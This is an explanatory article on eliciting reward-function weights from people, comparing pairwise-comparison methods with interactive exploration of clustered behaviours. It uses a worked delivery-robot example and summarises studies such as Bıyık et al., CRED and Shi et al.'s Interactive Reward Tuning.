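# Eliciting reward weights from people: interactive methods compared with pairwise comparison

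## Reward functions, weights and hidden preferences

Reward weight elicitation means working out, from a person's judgements, how much each of several goals should count for an artificial agent. A robot that carries parcels should be both fast and quiet, so somebody has to decide how much extra noise is acceptable to save a minute. People often have a view on such trade-offs but cannot express it as a number. Researchers therefore ask them for something easier, usually a choice between two recorded runs of the agent, and compute the weights from the answers. Other methods let the person explore many runs on a screen and judge them in groups.

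In reinforcement learning, an *agent*, which is a program or robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. At each step it observes a *state*, such as its position and speed, and takes an *action*, such as turning its wheels. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, typically a neural network. A *behaviour*, also called a trajectory, is the sequence of states and actions in one recorded run. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and the sum of these numbers is the behaviour's *return*. (Many systems count later steps slightly less, which makes no difference to what follows.) Training searches for the policy with the highest average return and does not correct for anything the reward function leaves out.

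### The linear reward

A *feature* is a measured quantity that the reward function counts, such as speed or noise. The usual reward function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

Here φ is the list of d features at one step and w is the list of their reward weights. A behaviour's score is the sum of the rewards w·φ from every step, so it equals w·Φ, where Φ lists each feature's total over the run.

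Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every behaviour's score by that number, so the ranking of behaviours and the best policy stay the same. Weights of 2 and 1, for example, produce the same ranking as weights of 200 and 100. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this positive linear scaling. Elicitation therefore only has to find the ratios between weights, and researchers usually restrict the size of the weight vector w. Shi, Zhu and colleagues, in *Interactive Reward Tuning*, keep its length at or below 1. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023), in *Promptable Behaviors*, require weights that are never negative and sum to 1, which leaves one fewer number to find.

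### A delivery robot

For example, a delivery robot might be scored on speed and quietness, each from 0 to 1. Speed has weight a and quietness has weight 1 − a, so a alone determines the trade-off between them. The robot can do three things.

| Behaviour | Speed | Quietness | Score at a = 0.2 | Score at a = 0.5 | Score at a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creep | 0.2 | 1.0 | **0.84** | 0.60 | 0.36 |
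| Steady pace | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| Sprint | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.55 | **0.82** |

The robot should creep when the weight a is below 0.375, keep a steady pace from there to about 0.67, and sprint above that. A small error in estimating a can therefore matter more than a large one. If the true value is 0.40, an estimate of 0.60 still produces the right behaviour, but if the true value is 0.65, an estimate of 0.68 makes the robot sprint when it should keep a steady pace.

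Real systems work in much the same way but with more features. Hwang and colleagues describe a household robot searching for an object at midnight while a child sleeps. They suggest a weight of 0 on time efficiency, 0.3 on exploration and 0.7 on safety, which here means not bumping into things. For a user in a hurry, the weight on time efficiency becomes 1 and the other two become 0.

The linear form also fails to capture some preferences. If a middling option that scores 0.5 for speed and 0.6 for quietness replaces the steady pace, many people might choose it as a decent compromise, yet no value of a makes it the best. Creeping beats it whenever a is below 0.57, and sprinting beats it whenever a is above 0.5. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that linear weights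 cannot select trade-offs where the frontier of achievable results curves inward. They use linear weights anyway because these are simple to compute with and easy to read.

### Why writing the weights down is hard

In practice, features are measured in different units. If speed is in metres per second and noise is in decibels, giving each a weight of 1 doesn't make them equally important. The designer has to guess the weights, train an agent, watch how it behaves and guess again.

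For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked eight research teams how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues then used nine published reward functions to score two imaginary drives, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. For each function, they also calculated the crash rate above which leaving the car parked would score better on average. None of these thresholds was stricter than their rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one function came from a racing game, where a strict threshold wouldn't be expected. The functions came from specialists publishing in good venues,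 and the error was in the relative size of a few weights.

Watching the trained agent reveals some errors in the reward weights, but only in the situations the designer thought to test. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a written reward function is best read as an observation about what the designer wants, made with particular training scenarios in mind. In new environments, the same weights can produce behavior that nobody intended.

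Trial and error is also slow. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match an expert's preferences. All participants could see how their current weights scored pairs of recorded landings, and six also saw a single figure for how well those scores agreed with the expert's choices. The five without that figure adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final weights landed on the pad in 20% of runs. The other six averaged 44 adjustments, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs. The size of this gap is uncertain because the groups were small (the standard errors are near 20 percentage points), but both groups had to make many adjustments. Participants only re-scored old recordings, and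 waiting for an agent to retrain would have made the process slower.

Language models now run much of this loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model proposes reward code, trains policies on it, evaluates them and revises the code. In one round on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight candidate rewards, and the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Most of the code was a weighted sum, and later rounds mainly tuned the coefficients. A high score did not guarantee acceptable conduct. One policy for scratching a patient's itch did well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automation makes it easier to try out candidate rewards, but a person still has to supply the information about which trade-off is right.

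### Latent utility and the weight distribution

People waiting for a parcel don't have a value like a = 0.45 in mind, but if they see two runs of the robot, they can often say which is better. Knox and colleagues make the more general point that people find it hard to score behaviours consistently but sometimes find it easy to judge one better than another.

Researchers assume that such judgements reflect a *latent utility*, the value that the person places on each behaviour. It cannot be measured directly, so a system must infer it from the person's answers. Researchers usually assume that this utility has the same linear form as the reward, with the person's own unknown weights. Hwang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and also assume that the weights stay constant over time. Either of these assumptions about people could be false.

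Answers rarely single out one set of weights. Skalse and colleagues treat the reward as a hidden parameter that even unlimited data may identify only in part. In the delivery example, error-free choices among the three behaviours could not distinguish a = 0.40 from a = 0.50, because both values rank the steady pace first, creeping second and sprinting last. The ambiguity is harmless here because the steady pace is best under either value. It would matter if the robot later learned a fourth behaviour that was best under only one of them.

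A system therefore does better to keep a *weight distribution*, p(w), than a single guess. The distribution assigns a probability to every possible set of weights. Before the person has answered any questions, the delivery robot might treat all values of a from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives a 37.5% chance that the person wants creeping, 29% for the steady pace and 33% for sprinting. Each answer then shifts probability towards the weights that make that answer likely.

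### Two models of a noisy answer

To calculate how likely an answer was, the system needs a model of how people answer. Shi and colleagues use both standard models.

In the threshold model, a person cannot perceive small differences in utility. If the utilities of two behaviours differ by no more than a threshold ε, the person calls them equal; if the gap is larger, the person picks the better one. For example, a customer with a = 0.5 and ε = 0.12 chooses the steady pace over the sprint, because its utility is 0.15 higher, but sees no difference between the steady pace and creeping, where the gap is only 0.10. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows how a query that looks sensible can fail for this reason. If a robot's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the efficient query offers 4.9 against 5.1, because a correct answer would rule out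 half the possibilities, but no user can tell those two speeds apart.

The Boltzmann model has no cut-off. Better options are chosen more often, and a number β sets how much more often. With U for utility, the probability of choosing behaviour A over behaviour B is

P(A over B) = exp(βU(A)) / [exp(βU(A)) + exp(βU(B))]

At β = 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they choose the better option more often. When the same customer compares the steady pace with the sprint, they choose correctly 82% of the time at β = 10 and 99.9% of the time at β = 50. When they compare it with creeping, where the gap is smaller, they choose correctly 73% of the time at β = 10. With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that much of the field still uses for choices between two options.

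Under a strict threshold, one wrong click on a clear-cut pair permanently rules out the person's true weights, whereas under the Boltzmann model it only makes them less probable, and later answers can restore them. Bıyık and colleagues combine the two ideas by adding an "About Equal" button and a minimum perceivable difference δ. With δ = 1, the value used in their simulations, the model gives a 46% chance that a person comparing two equally good behaviours presses that button; otherwise the person picks one at random. Studies of consistency show that people depart from all of these models.

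The scale of the weights does not affect which behaviour is best, but for a given β it does affect the choice probabilities. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves those probabilities unchanged, so choices alone cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences and low reliability from one with mild preferences and high reliability. Fixing the size of w removes this ambiguity by convention, and β alone then represents reliability.

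### One policy for every set of weights

A person can only judge behaviours that exist, so if each new value of a meant training a new robot, a query could take days to prepare. The usual remedy is a *weight-conditioned policy*, a single network that takes both the state and the weights as input, written π(action | state, w). At the start of each training run, the software draws random weights, feeds them to the network and uses them to compute the reward. Over many runs, the network learns what to do for any weights it may receive. An operator can then change a from 0.2 to 0.8, and the delivery robot goes from moving very slowly to moving very fast without further training.

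Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) gave an early version for linear preferences in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, and *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies the idea to humanoid robots. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) give the clearest account of the time saved. They trained a two-legged robot with seven reward terms in about five days. They then tuned the weights for a double pirouette in about one day of experiments on the robot itself, putting more weight on velocity at the start of the spin and more on smoothness at the end. They note that the same tuning would have been infeasible if each attempt had taken five days. Their policy earned a somewhat lower total reward than one trained for a single fixed set of weights.

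Changing the weights given to such a policy does not always have the intended effect. De las Heras Molins and colleagues measured, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether raising a goal's weight made the agent achieve more of that goal. Three goals in Tetris scored between 0.70 and 0.87, but one goal in the game Snake scored −0.66, so raising its weight produced less of it. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a related failure to a training shortcut that replaces the weights requested in a run with the trade-off the agent actually achieved. A simulated hopper that falls over within a few dozen steps achieves much the same trade-off whatever weights were requested, so the network ends up training on a narrow cluster of weights.

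An elicitation system may attribute a person's answer to the weights it gave the policy and ignore the features of the behaviour the person saw. If the policy follows those weights poorly, the inferred preference will be wrong even though the person answered correctly.

### Known features or a learned reward model

Everything so far assumes a fixed list of features. The unknown is then a short list of numbers, at most five in the work of Hwang and colleagues, and anyone can read the result. But a fixed list also limits which preferences people can express. If a customer minds the robot blocking the pavement, no value of a can represent that.

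The alternative is to train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts reward directly from states and actions. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the common method, which is to collect choices between pairs of behaviours and then adjust the network until the Bradley–Terry formula makes those choices as probable as possible. Nobody has to name the features in advance, but the answers must determine a whole network instead of a handful of weights, and the result is much harder to inspect. The two approaches share their queries and answer models, so findings about one are often relevant to the other. However, the number of questions needed to fix four weights is a poor guide to the number needed to train a network.

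The usefulness of either approach depends on effort and reliability. Effort is how many queries, or how many minutes of a person's attention, it takes to get close to what that person wants. Reliability is whether the answers reflect a preference the person would stand by, and whether an agent trained on the result behaves as they hoped. The two are linked because, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, every question takes the user's time and hard questions lead to wrong answers.

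## Learning weights from pairwise comparisons

The standard way to learn somebody's reward weights is to show them two behaviours, ask which is better, and repeat. This is easier for people than writing the weights down, which requires numbers most of them don't have, or demonstrating the right behaviour, which takes skill. As examples of behaviour that is hard to demonstrate, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) give moving a robot arm with many joints and performing an aggressive driving manoeuvre, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Demonstrations can also mislead because what people prefer tends to differ from what they demonstrate (Bıyık and Sadigh, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, 2018).

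Choosing between two recordings needs no such skill, and it is quick. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave contractors one or two sentences about a task and then showed them pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds. The average answer took three to five seconds. They also found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. With 900 answers, collected in less than an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. (The researchers answered those 900 questions themselves.)

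### From one choice to new probabilities

The Bradley–Terry formula can be rewritten to show that only the gap between the two scores matters:

P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(Φ_A − Φ_B)))

As before, Φ lists a behaviour's feature totals and β is the person's reliability. Two behaviours with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other. Adding the same bonus to both scores doesn't change these chances, so we can't tell from the choices whether either behaviour is good, only which is better.

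After each answer, the system applies Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w)

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights w by the chance that a person with those weights would have given the observed answer, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Repeating this for every answer assumes that one mistake doesn't make another more likely.

Suppose β is 5 and the delivery robot's customer has a speed weight a of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, all equally likely at first. Run A has speed 1.0 and quietness 0.2, and Run B has speed 0.4 and quietness 0.9. The customer picks A.

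| Speed weight a | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of picking A | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

The choice makes a weight of 0.2 unlikely but barely changes the probability of 0.5, because a customer with that weight would find the two runs nearly equal and pick A 44% of the time. It is also too early to act on the most likely weight, a = 0.8, which favours sprinting. When scores are linear in the weight, the behaviour with the best expected score is the one that is best at the average weight, which is now 0.66. At that weight, keeping a steady pace is still narrowly better than creeping or sprinting.

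Bıyık and Sadigh draw 1,000 samples of the weights, because real systems have infinitely many candidates and can't list them all in a table. They use a Metropolis algorithm, which takes a random walk through the possible weights and visits each region in proportion to its probability. To speed up the sampling, they replace the Bradley–Terry curve with a simpler one that leaves weights that agree with an answer at full probability and reduces the probability of the others according to how strongly they disagree.

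### Choosing the next pair

The answers to many pairs reveal almost nothing about the weights, so Sadigh and colleagues had the system choose which pair to show, a technique called *active query selection*. Their criterion was the *volume* of possible weights that an answer removes. To compute it, the system multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of the answer given that candidate, as in Bayes' rule, but doesn't rescale the results. The volume removed is the amount by which their sum falls short of 1. In the example, picking A removes 0.54 and picking B removes 0.46. The system doesn't know which answer the person will give, so in Bıyık and Sadigh's account of the method, it searches for the pair whose smaller volume is as large as possible.

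This criterion can give its highest score to a question that teaches the system nothing. If the system shows the customer the same run twice, every candidate weight predicts a 50% chance of either answer, so either answer removes exactly 0.5. That is more than the 0.46 removed by the useful pair, yet rescaling returns all the probabilities to where they started. Bıyık and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that identical options always achieve the highest possible score under volume removal. They concluded that the method had worked in practice only because the search tended to settle on some other pair before it found an identical one.

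They proposed choosing the pair with the greatest *information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce the system's uncertainty about w. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The gain splits into two parts:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty of a person with known weights

The first part is large when the system can't predict the answer, and the second is large when the person would be guessing. Two identical runs score 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. For runs A and B, the uncertainty about which the customer will pick is 0.996 bits, close to the maximum of 1. If the system knew the customer's weights, 0.69 bits would still remain on average, so the question scores about 0.30 bits. The criterion therefore favours questions that people can answer with confidence, and it takes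 no more computation than volume removal.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people watching a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, shuffled together and unlabelled. In every task, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that resulted from those answers. The experimenters had first asked everyone to rank the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. People who skip this step may answer less consistently.

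Questions also take up people's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question from its expected information gain, and stop when the penalty exceeds the gain for even the best remaining question. They prove that planning several questions ahead would not change this decision, because a question can't be expected to yield more information after other answers than it would now. With a penalty of 0.25 bits per question, runs A and B would be worth showing once. After the customer has picked A, showing them again would yield only 0.20 bits, so the robot should stop unless it has a better pair. Choosing the penalty is hard because it means weighing bits of information against a person's patience. For their own tests, Bıyık and colleagues tuned the penalty on 100 simulated users by finding the point at which further questions stopped improving the estimate.

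Choosing questions well also takes computing time. After every answer, the system has to resample the weights and search for a new pair while the person waits. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) report in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that participants complained about the speed in a study by Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*. One remedy is to prepare questions in batches. Bıyık and Sadigh start from 500,000 random pairs and select ten at a time. Taking the ten highest-scoring pairs produces near-copies of one question, so one of their methods takes the best 200, finds the two most alike, drops the less informative one, and repeats this until ten remain. The 2024 paper draws batches at random, favouring sets of informative but dissimilar questions. Batches shorten the wait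 and let several people with similar preferences answer at once, but they require some extra questions because an answer can't influence the rest of its own batch.

### Cutting away possible weights

Market researchers have long used a more geometric method, which Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) describe in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*. The method assumes that people never answer wrongly. Runs A and B score the same when a is 0.54, so a customer who picks A must have a higher value of a, and the system can discard all values below 0.54. The ideal next pair would score the same when a is 0.77, the midpoint of the remaining range. Ten such halvings would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

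With several weights, the possible values form a flat-sided solid. Each pair of behaviours splits it along a *cutting plane*, the set of weights at which the two behaviours score equally, and the system keeps the piece that matches the person's answer. The usual method is to choose pairs whose cutting plane passes through the middle of the solid and across its longest axis, so that each answer removes roughly half of it.

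Halving the volume can still leave the solid wide in some directions. Repeated cuts that are nearly parallel leave a thin, wide slab, in which some trade-offs are known precisely and others hardly at all. Wei and colleagues therefore choose a set of cuts at right angles to one another, then construct the pairs that produce them. They prove that this makes the solid's greatest width shrink at a steady rate, but the proof still assumes error-free answers.

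Cutting through the middle also brings back the problem of hard questions. If two options tie at the central weights, a person whose true weights are near the centre will find them about equally attractive. As the estimate improves, the true weights of the person answering tend to be closer to the centre, so the choice gets harder. The method can keep the options visibly different, by having each offer much more of a different good thing, but the choice will still be close.

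### A hybrid of cutting and sieving

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-phase method for finding out how people think a heart-transplant system should balance six outcomes, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance donor hearts travel. Participants compared two tables of results for the whole system, not two patients, and could also answer "too close to call".

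The first phase uses cutting planes:

1. Start with every set of six weights that are non-negative and sum to 1.
2. Find the *analytic centre* of the remaining weights, a point that stays well away from all the walls at once. Before any answers, this point gives all six outcomes equal weight.
3. Find the direction in which the weights are least certain, and step a short way from the centre both ways along it. This gives two tables of results that tie at the central weights.
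4. Ask which table is better, and remove the weights that disagree with the answer.
5. Repeat up to 30 times, or stop sooner if the remaining weights are close enough together.

The second phase finds the person's weights by finding their favourite table. The software covers the range of possible outcomes with a fine grid of millions of candidate tables, each treated as a list of six numbers and scaled to length 1. If the person's weights w also have length 1, the score w·x is highest when the table x points in the same direction as w, so the six numbers in their favourite table are their weights.

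No one could look through millions of tables, so the software sieves them. It starts with the table closest to the analytic centre as the champion and discards every table that can't beat it under any weights left over from the first phase. It then takes a small random sample of the survivors and adds the champion. The person ranks these through pairwise comparisons, and the winner becomes the new champion. Because the scores are linear, this ranking also settles many other comparisons, and the software discards every table that must lose to the champion. In the basic version of sieving, each round removes at least half the candidates on average. When only a few are left, the person compares them directly.

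Each phase makes up for a weakness in the other. Cutting makes fast progress at first but can stall, and it has no limit on the number of questions that is known in advance. Sieving has such a limit, but in simulations with six weights, it needed more than 100 questions to reach high precision on its own. The hybrid keeps the limit and needed only about 40 questions per person in the heart-transplant study.

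Again, the guarantee that the result will be within a chosen error assumes perfect answers. The first phase can tolerate small errors by keeping weights that only slightly contradict an answer. Sieving is more sensitive, because discarding a table may depend on a chain of comparisons whose small errors add up. With large random errors in the simulated answers, the final weights were off by up to about 0.35, against a target of 0.05. The hybrid's error was still 30% lower than that of a rival algorithm, which had needed about as many questions as the hybrid when the answers were perfect.

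### Designing the pair and its surroundings

A table of imagined results can contain almost any numbers, but a robot's run has to be physically possible and fit the streets it drives through. Picking from random runs gives realistic pairs, but random driving rarely produces anything a customer would want. *CRED* (counterfactual reasoning and environment design; Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead builds each pair from competing guesses about what the customer wants.

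The system samples many sets of weights from p(w) and keeps a few that differ strongly from one another. For each set it keeps, it plans the behaviour that would be best if those weights were the true ones. It then computes the information gain for every pair of planned behaviours and shows the person the pair with the highest gain.

For the delivery robot with three equally likely weights, the planned behaviours are creeping (a = 0.2), the steady pace (a = 0.5) and sprinting (a = 0.8). With β = 5, comparing creeping with sprinting gives 0.42 bits of information, comparing the steady pace with sprinting gives 0.16, and comparing the steady pace with creeping gives 0.14. The system would therefore show creeping and sprinting, which is also a better question than comparing runs A and B.

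Sometimes no pair of runs can show which of two guesses about a customer's preferences is right. If the shortest route is paved all the way, a customer who hates grass and a customer who doesn't mind it both want that route. CRED can alter the simulated streets, for instance by turning part of the route to grass, so that the two customers want different routes. It can't try every possible map, so it tests a few and fits a statistical model that predicts how informative untested maps would be and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tests a map whose prediction is either high or very uncertain, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The method takes a lot of computation because each map needs its own set of planned runs. In a study where researchers told 25 participants what to prefer, CRED generally recovered those preferences more accurately than two other ways of generating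 pairs.

The customer is then judging a street that may not exist. The answer is useful only if the same weights apply on real streets, which the linear reward assumes.

### Training a reward model from pairs

Christiano and colleagues used pairwise comparisons to train a reward model without a list of features. The model is a network that predicts a reward for each step of a clip, and the sum of these predictions is the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the person calls two clips equally good, the training target is 50% for each. If the person can't compare them, the pair is excluded from the data. Meanwhile, the agent trains on rewards from the latest reward model and produces new clips for people to judge.

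They also changed the answer model to assume that a person responds at random 10% of the time. The plain formula treats a wrong answer as almost impossible when one clip is far better, but people sometimes click the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. Without the 10% allowance, a few of these mistakes could distort the network badly.

The method chose questions by training three reward models on different samples of the answers and asking about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This took little computation but was unreliable, and in some tasks random pairs worked better. Careful selection is thus less certain to help with a large network than with a handful of weights, partly because disagreement among three networks only roughly approximates information gain. The method also needed far more answers, 700 for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which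 took a person between half an hour and five hours.

People also had to stay available to answer comparisons while the agent learned. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips.

### Complaints about pairwise comparison

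A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, however much the person knows. A customer who finds run A vastly better gives the same answer as one who slightly prefers it. Palan and colleagues call preference-based learning very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous function of many variables from yes-or-no answers.

The answer also doesn't include the customer's reason for the choice. If a customer rejects run A because the robot blocked the pavement, and blocking the pavement isn't a feature, the system will attribute the choice to quietness. In the earlier example, picking B would raise the probability of a = 0.2 from 0.33 to 0.56, whatever the reason.

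Active selection adds another drawback because the system decides what the person sees. A customer who wonders how the robot behaves at a crossing cannot ask, and may have to judge many dull pairs. In the heart-transplant study, people who gave up did so after 8.3 questions on average, about a fifth of the way through, though they may have left for other reasons.

The delivery robot example shows how repetitive the questions can become. The most informative first question asks the customer to compare creeping with sprinting. Whichever they pick, the same comparison is also the most informative second question, worth at least 0.23 bits, while the other two pairs are each worth less than 0.10. The formula counts the second answer as new evidence, although a customer who remembers the first will probably repeat it. A designer can forbid exact repeats, and a real robot has more than three behaviours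 to show, but there is still a risk of asking nearly identical questions, as the work on batches found.

The customer in this example also never sees the steady pace. Someone with a = 0.5 likes it best by a clear margin, but has to choose repeatedly between two extremes that they find almost equally poor. If the system had shown all three runs together, they could have picked the steady one.

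## Learning weights by exploring groups of behaviour

Several research teams have built displays that let people look over many runs at once. Software generates a large set of behaviours and groups them by similarity. The person then browses the set, opens behaviours that seem promising, and judges whole groups instead of single pairs.

The idea comes from computer graphics, where artists have to adjust settings such as the position of the lights in a scene. People often recognise a good result on sight but can't define it in advance, so *Design Galleries* (Marks, Andalman and colleagues, 1997) introduced software that computed a wide variety of results, typically overnight, and arranged them for browsing. One gallery held gaits for a simulated dog that hops on a single leg. The program varied 21 control values, simulated 30 seconds of hopping for each setting and threw out the runs in which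 the dog fell. It summarised every other run in 14 numbers, such as average speed and variation in hopping height, and placed similar gaits close together on a map. This method needs a measure of how alike two gaits are, but doesn't need a formula for a good gait.

A gallery of this kind ends with the user picking a favourite. To learn reward weights, a system also has to work out what that choice implies about them.

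### The procedure, step by step

In *Interactive Reward Tuning*, Shi and colleagues combine a browsable display with a weight distribution, p(w). Their algorithm has twelve lines, which amount to six steps:

1. Train a weight-conditioned policy on many sets of weights drawn from p(w).
2. Draw a fresh batch of weights from p(w), and run the policy once with each set to get a batch of behaviours.
3. Measure how similar the behaviours are and place them all on a two-dimensional map.
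4. Let the person explore the map and pick out the behaviours they like.
5. Update p(w), then go back to step 2, until the person has found the weights they want.
6. Train the policy further on those final weights.

All the slow training happens before or after the person's session. The procedure assumes that the policy already performs well for every set of weights a person might want. The extra training at the end is meant to recover the small amount of performance a policy loses by covering all weights.

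Step 3 needs a way to compare two recordings, which is difficult when the same movements happen at different times. Suppose one delivery robot waits two seconds at a kerb before driving off and another waits one second. Their speeds in each second are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 1, 1, so a second-by-second comparison finds a mismatch. *Dynamic time warping* stretches the recordings to line them up as well as possible, without changing the order of events, and adds up the remaining differences. Here it matches both zeros in the first run with the single zero in the second, so the distance between the runs is 0. The method also works on runs of different lengths. Its drawback is that it can ignore timing differences that matter to people, such as how long the robot waits.

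Shi and colleagues apply this measure to everything the agent observes, such as its joint angles at each moment. They then use *t-SNE*, a standard technique for drawing complicated data on a flat map. It converts the distances between behaviours into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges the behaviours on the map to match those probabilities as closely as possible. Similar behaviours therefore tend to form visible clusters. The gaps between distant clusters mean much less, so a cluster at the far edge of the map isn't necessarily the most extreme.

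The person selects points by dragging the mouse across them, and a chart shows the weights that produced those behaviours. The chart has one vertical axis for each weight and one line for each behaviour. If the lines bunch together near the bottom of the first axis and near the top of the fourth, the selected behaviours came from a small w₁ and a large w₄.

Clicking "Analyze" opens a second view with sample videos and charts of the agent's observations, actions and rewards over time. Each chart shows the selected runs as a band. A narrow band means the runs are nearly the same, so a few videos can represent the whole cluster. A wide band suggests the cluster contains different kinds of behaviour and should be examined more closely. The person can also filter out runs by their values at particular moments, or open a single run and step through its key frames.

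### Teaching a simulated walker the splits

Shi and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot. The aim is to make it do the splits, using a reward with four terms:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄

The term r₁ is the angle between the thighs, and r₂ rises as the body gets closer to the ground. The other two are penalties, r₃ for bent legs and r₄ for a tilted torso. Anyone who knows what the splits look like could suggest these terms, but deciding how much each should count is much harder.

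The map of sampled behaviours has two clusters, and the user starts with the larger one on the left. Its weights favour w₃ and w₄, the bands in its charts are narrow, and a sample video shows the robot keeping its body straight and falling down. The user can reject the whole cluster after very few videos. The weights also suggest that the robot falls because straightness counts for too much.

In the right-hand cluster, the weights favour w₁ and w₂ and the robot attempts the splits. The bands are wider, so the user looks more closely and finds two common mistakes. Sometimes the robot tips over and ends with its torso on the ground, and sometimes it fails to keep its legs straight. Both mistakes are easy to spot in the charts, so the user filters out runs in which the torso's height ends near zero and keeps those in which both leg angles end near zero. Only a few points remain, and the user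 watches them one by one. The final weights are 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and they produce a robot that does the splits. (They add up to 1.1, but only their ratios matter.)

The designers did this walkthrough themselves, without other participants, so it shows how the tool works but not how well other people would do with it. It also depends on the map containing the right behaviour. If no set of weights had produced a good finish, the filters would have left an empty map. The filters apply to the last moments of a run, whereas the reward adds up its four terms over every step. Filtering can pick out a run that ends well, but the final training uses only the weights behind that run.

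### Turning a chosen cluster into new weights

Line 10 of the algorithm is "Update p(w)", and Shi and colleagues don't specify the update rule. The choice of rule matters. In the delivery robot example, suppose the system draws ten equally likely values of the speed weight a and maps the resulting runs by their speed.

| Sampled values of a | Behaviour | Speed | Cluster on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
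| 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.3 | Creep | 0.2 | Quiet |
| 0.55, 0.6 | Steady pace | 0.7 | Fast |
| 0.7, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | Sprint | 1.0 | Fast |

The customer selects the fast cluster. The simplest rule keeps the six values in that cluster and discards the rest. The average of a is then 0.73, and the next batch comes from the fast end of the range. This makes quick progress, but if a customer whose true weight is a = 0.3 misread the map, the rule permanently excludes that weight.

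A more cautious rule assumes that the customer picks the right cluster 90% of the time. In Bayes' rule, each value in the fast cluster then counts 0.9 and each value in the quiet cluster 0.1:

(6 × 0.9) / (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) = 5.4 / 5.8 ≈ 0.93

The fast cluster now holds 93% of the probability, and the average of a is 0.70. If the customer chose the fast cluster by mistake, they can undo the choice by picking the quiet cluster the next time they see the same two clusters. That would return the quiet cluster to its original 40%, and picking it once more would raise it to 86%.

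The 90% is a guess, and it is the same for easy and hard choices. Shi and colleagues simulate users by applying the Boltzmann model to each cluster's average utility, and a system could use the same formula to update p(w). With β = 5, a customer with a = 0.95 would choose the fast cluster 96% of the time, while a customer with a = 0.55 would choose it only 59% of the time. After the customer chooses the fast cluster, it holds 91% of the probability, with more of it on the higher values of a.

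This formula works only if people judge a cluster by its average. A customer with a = 0.45 likes the steady pace best, scoring it 0.70, against 0.64 for creeping and about 0.51 for sprinting. The fast cluster contains two steady runs and four sprints, so its average is only 0.57. If this customer judges by averages, they will choose the quiet cluster and move away from their favourite behaviour. If they choose the cluster with the best run in it, they will pick the fast one, and the formula will give a misleading result. The instructions therefore have to tell users to judge clusters the way the model assumes.

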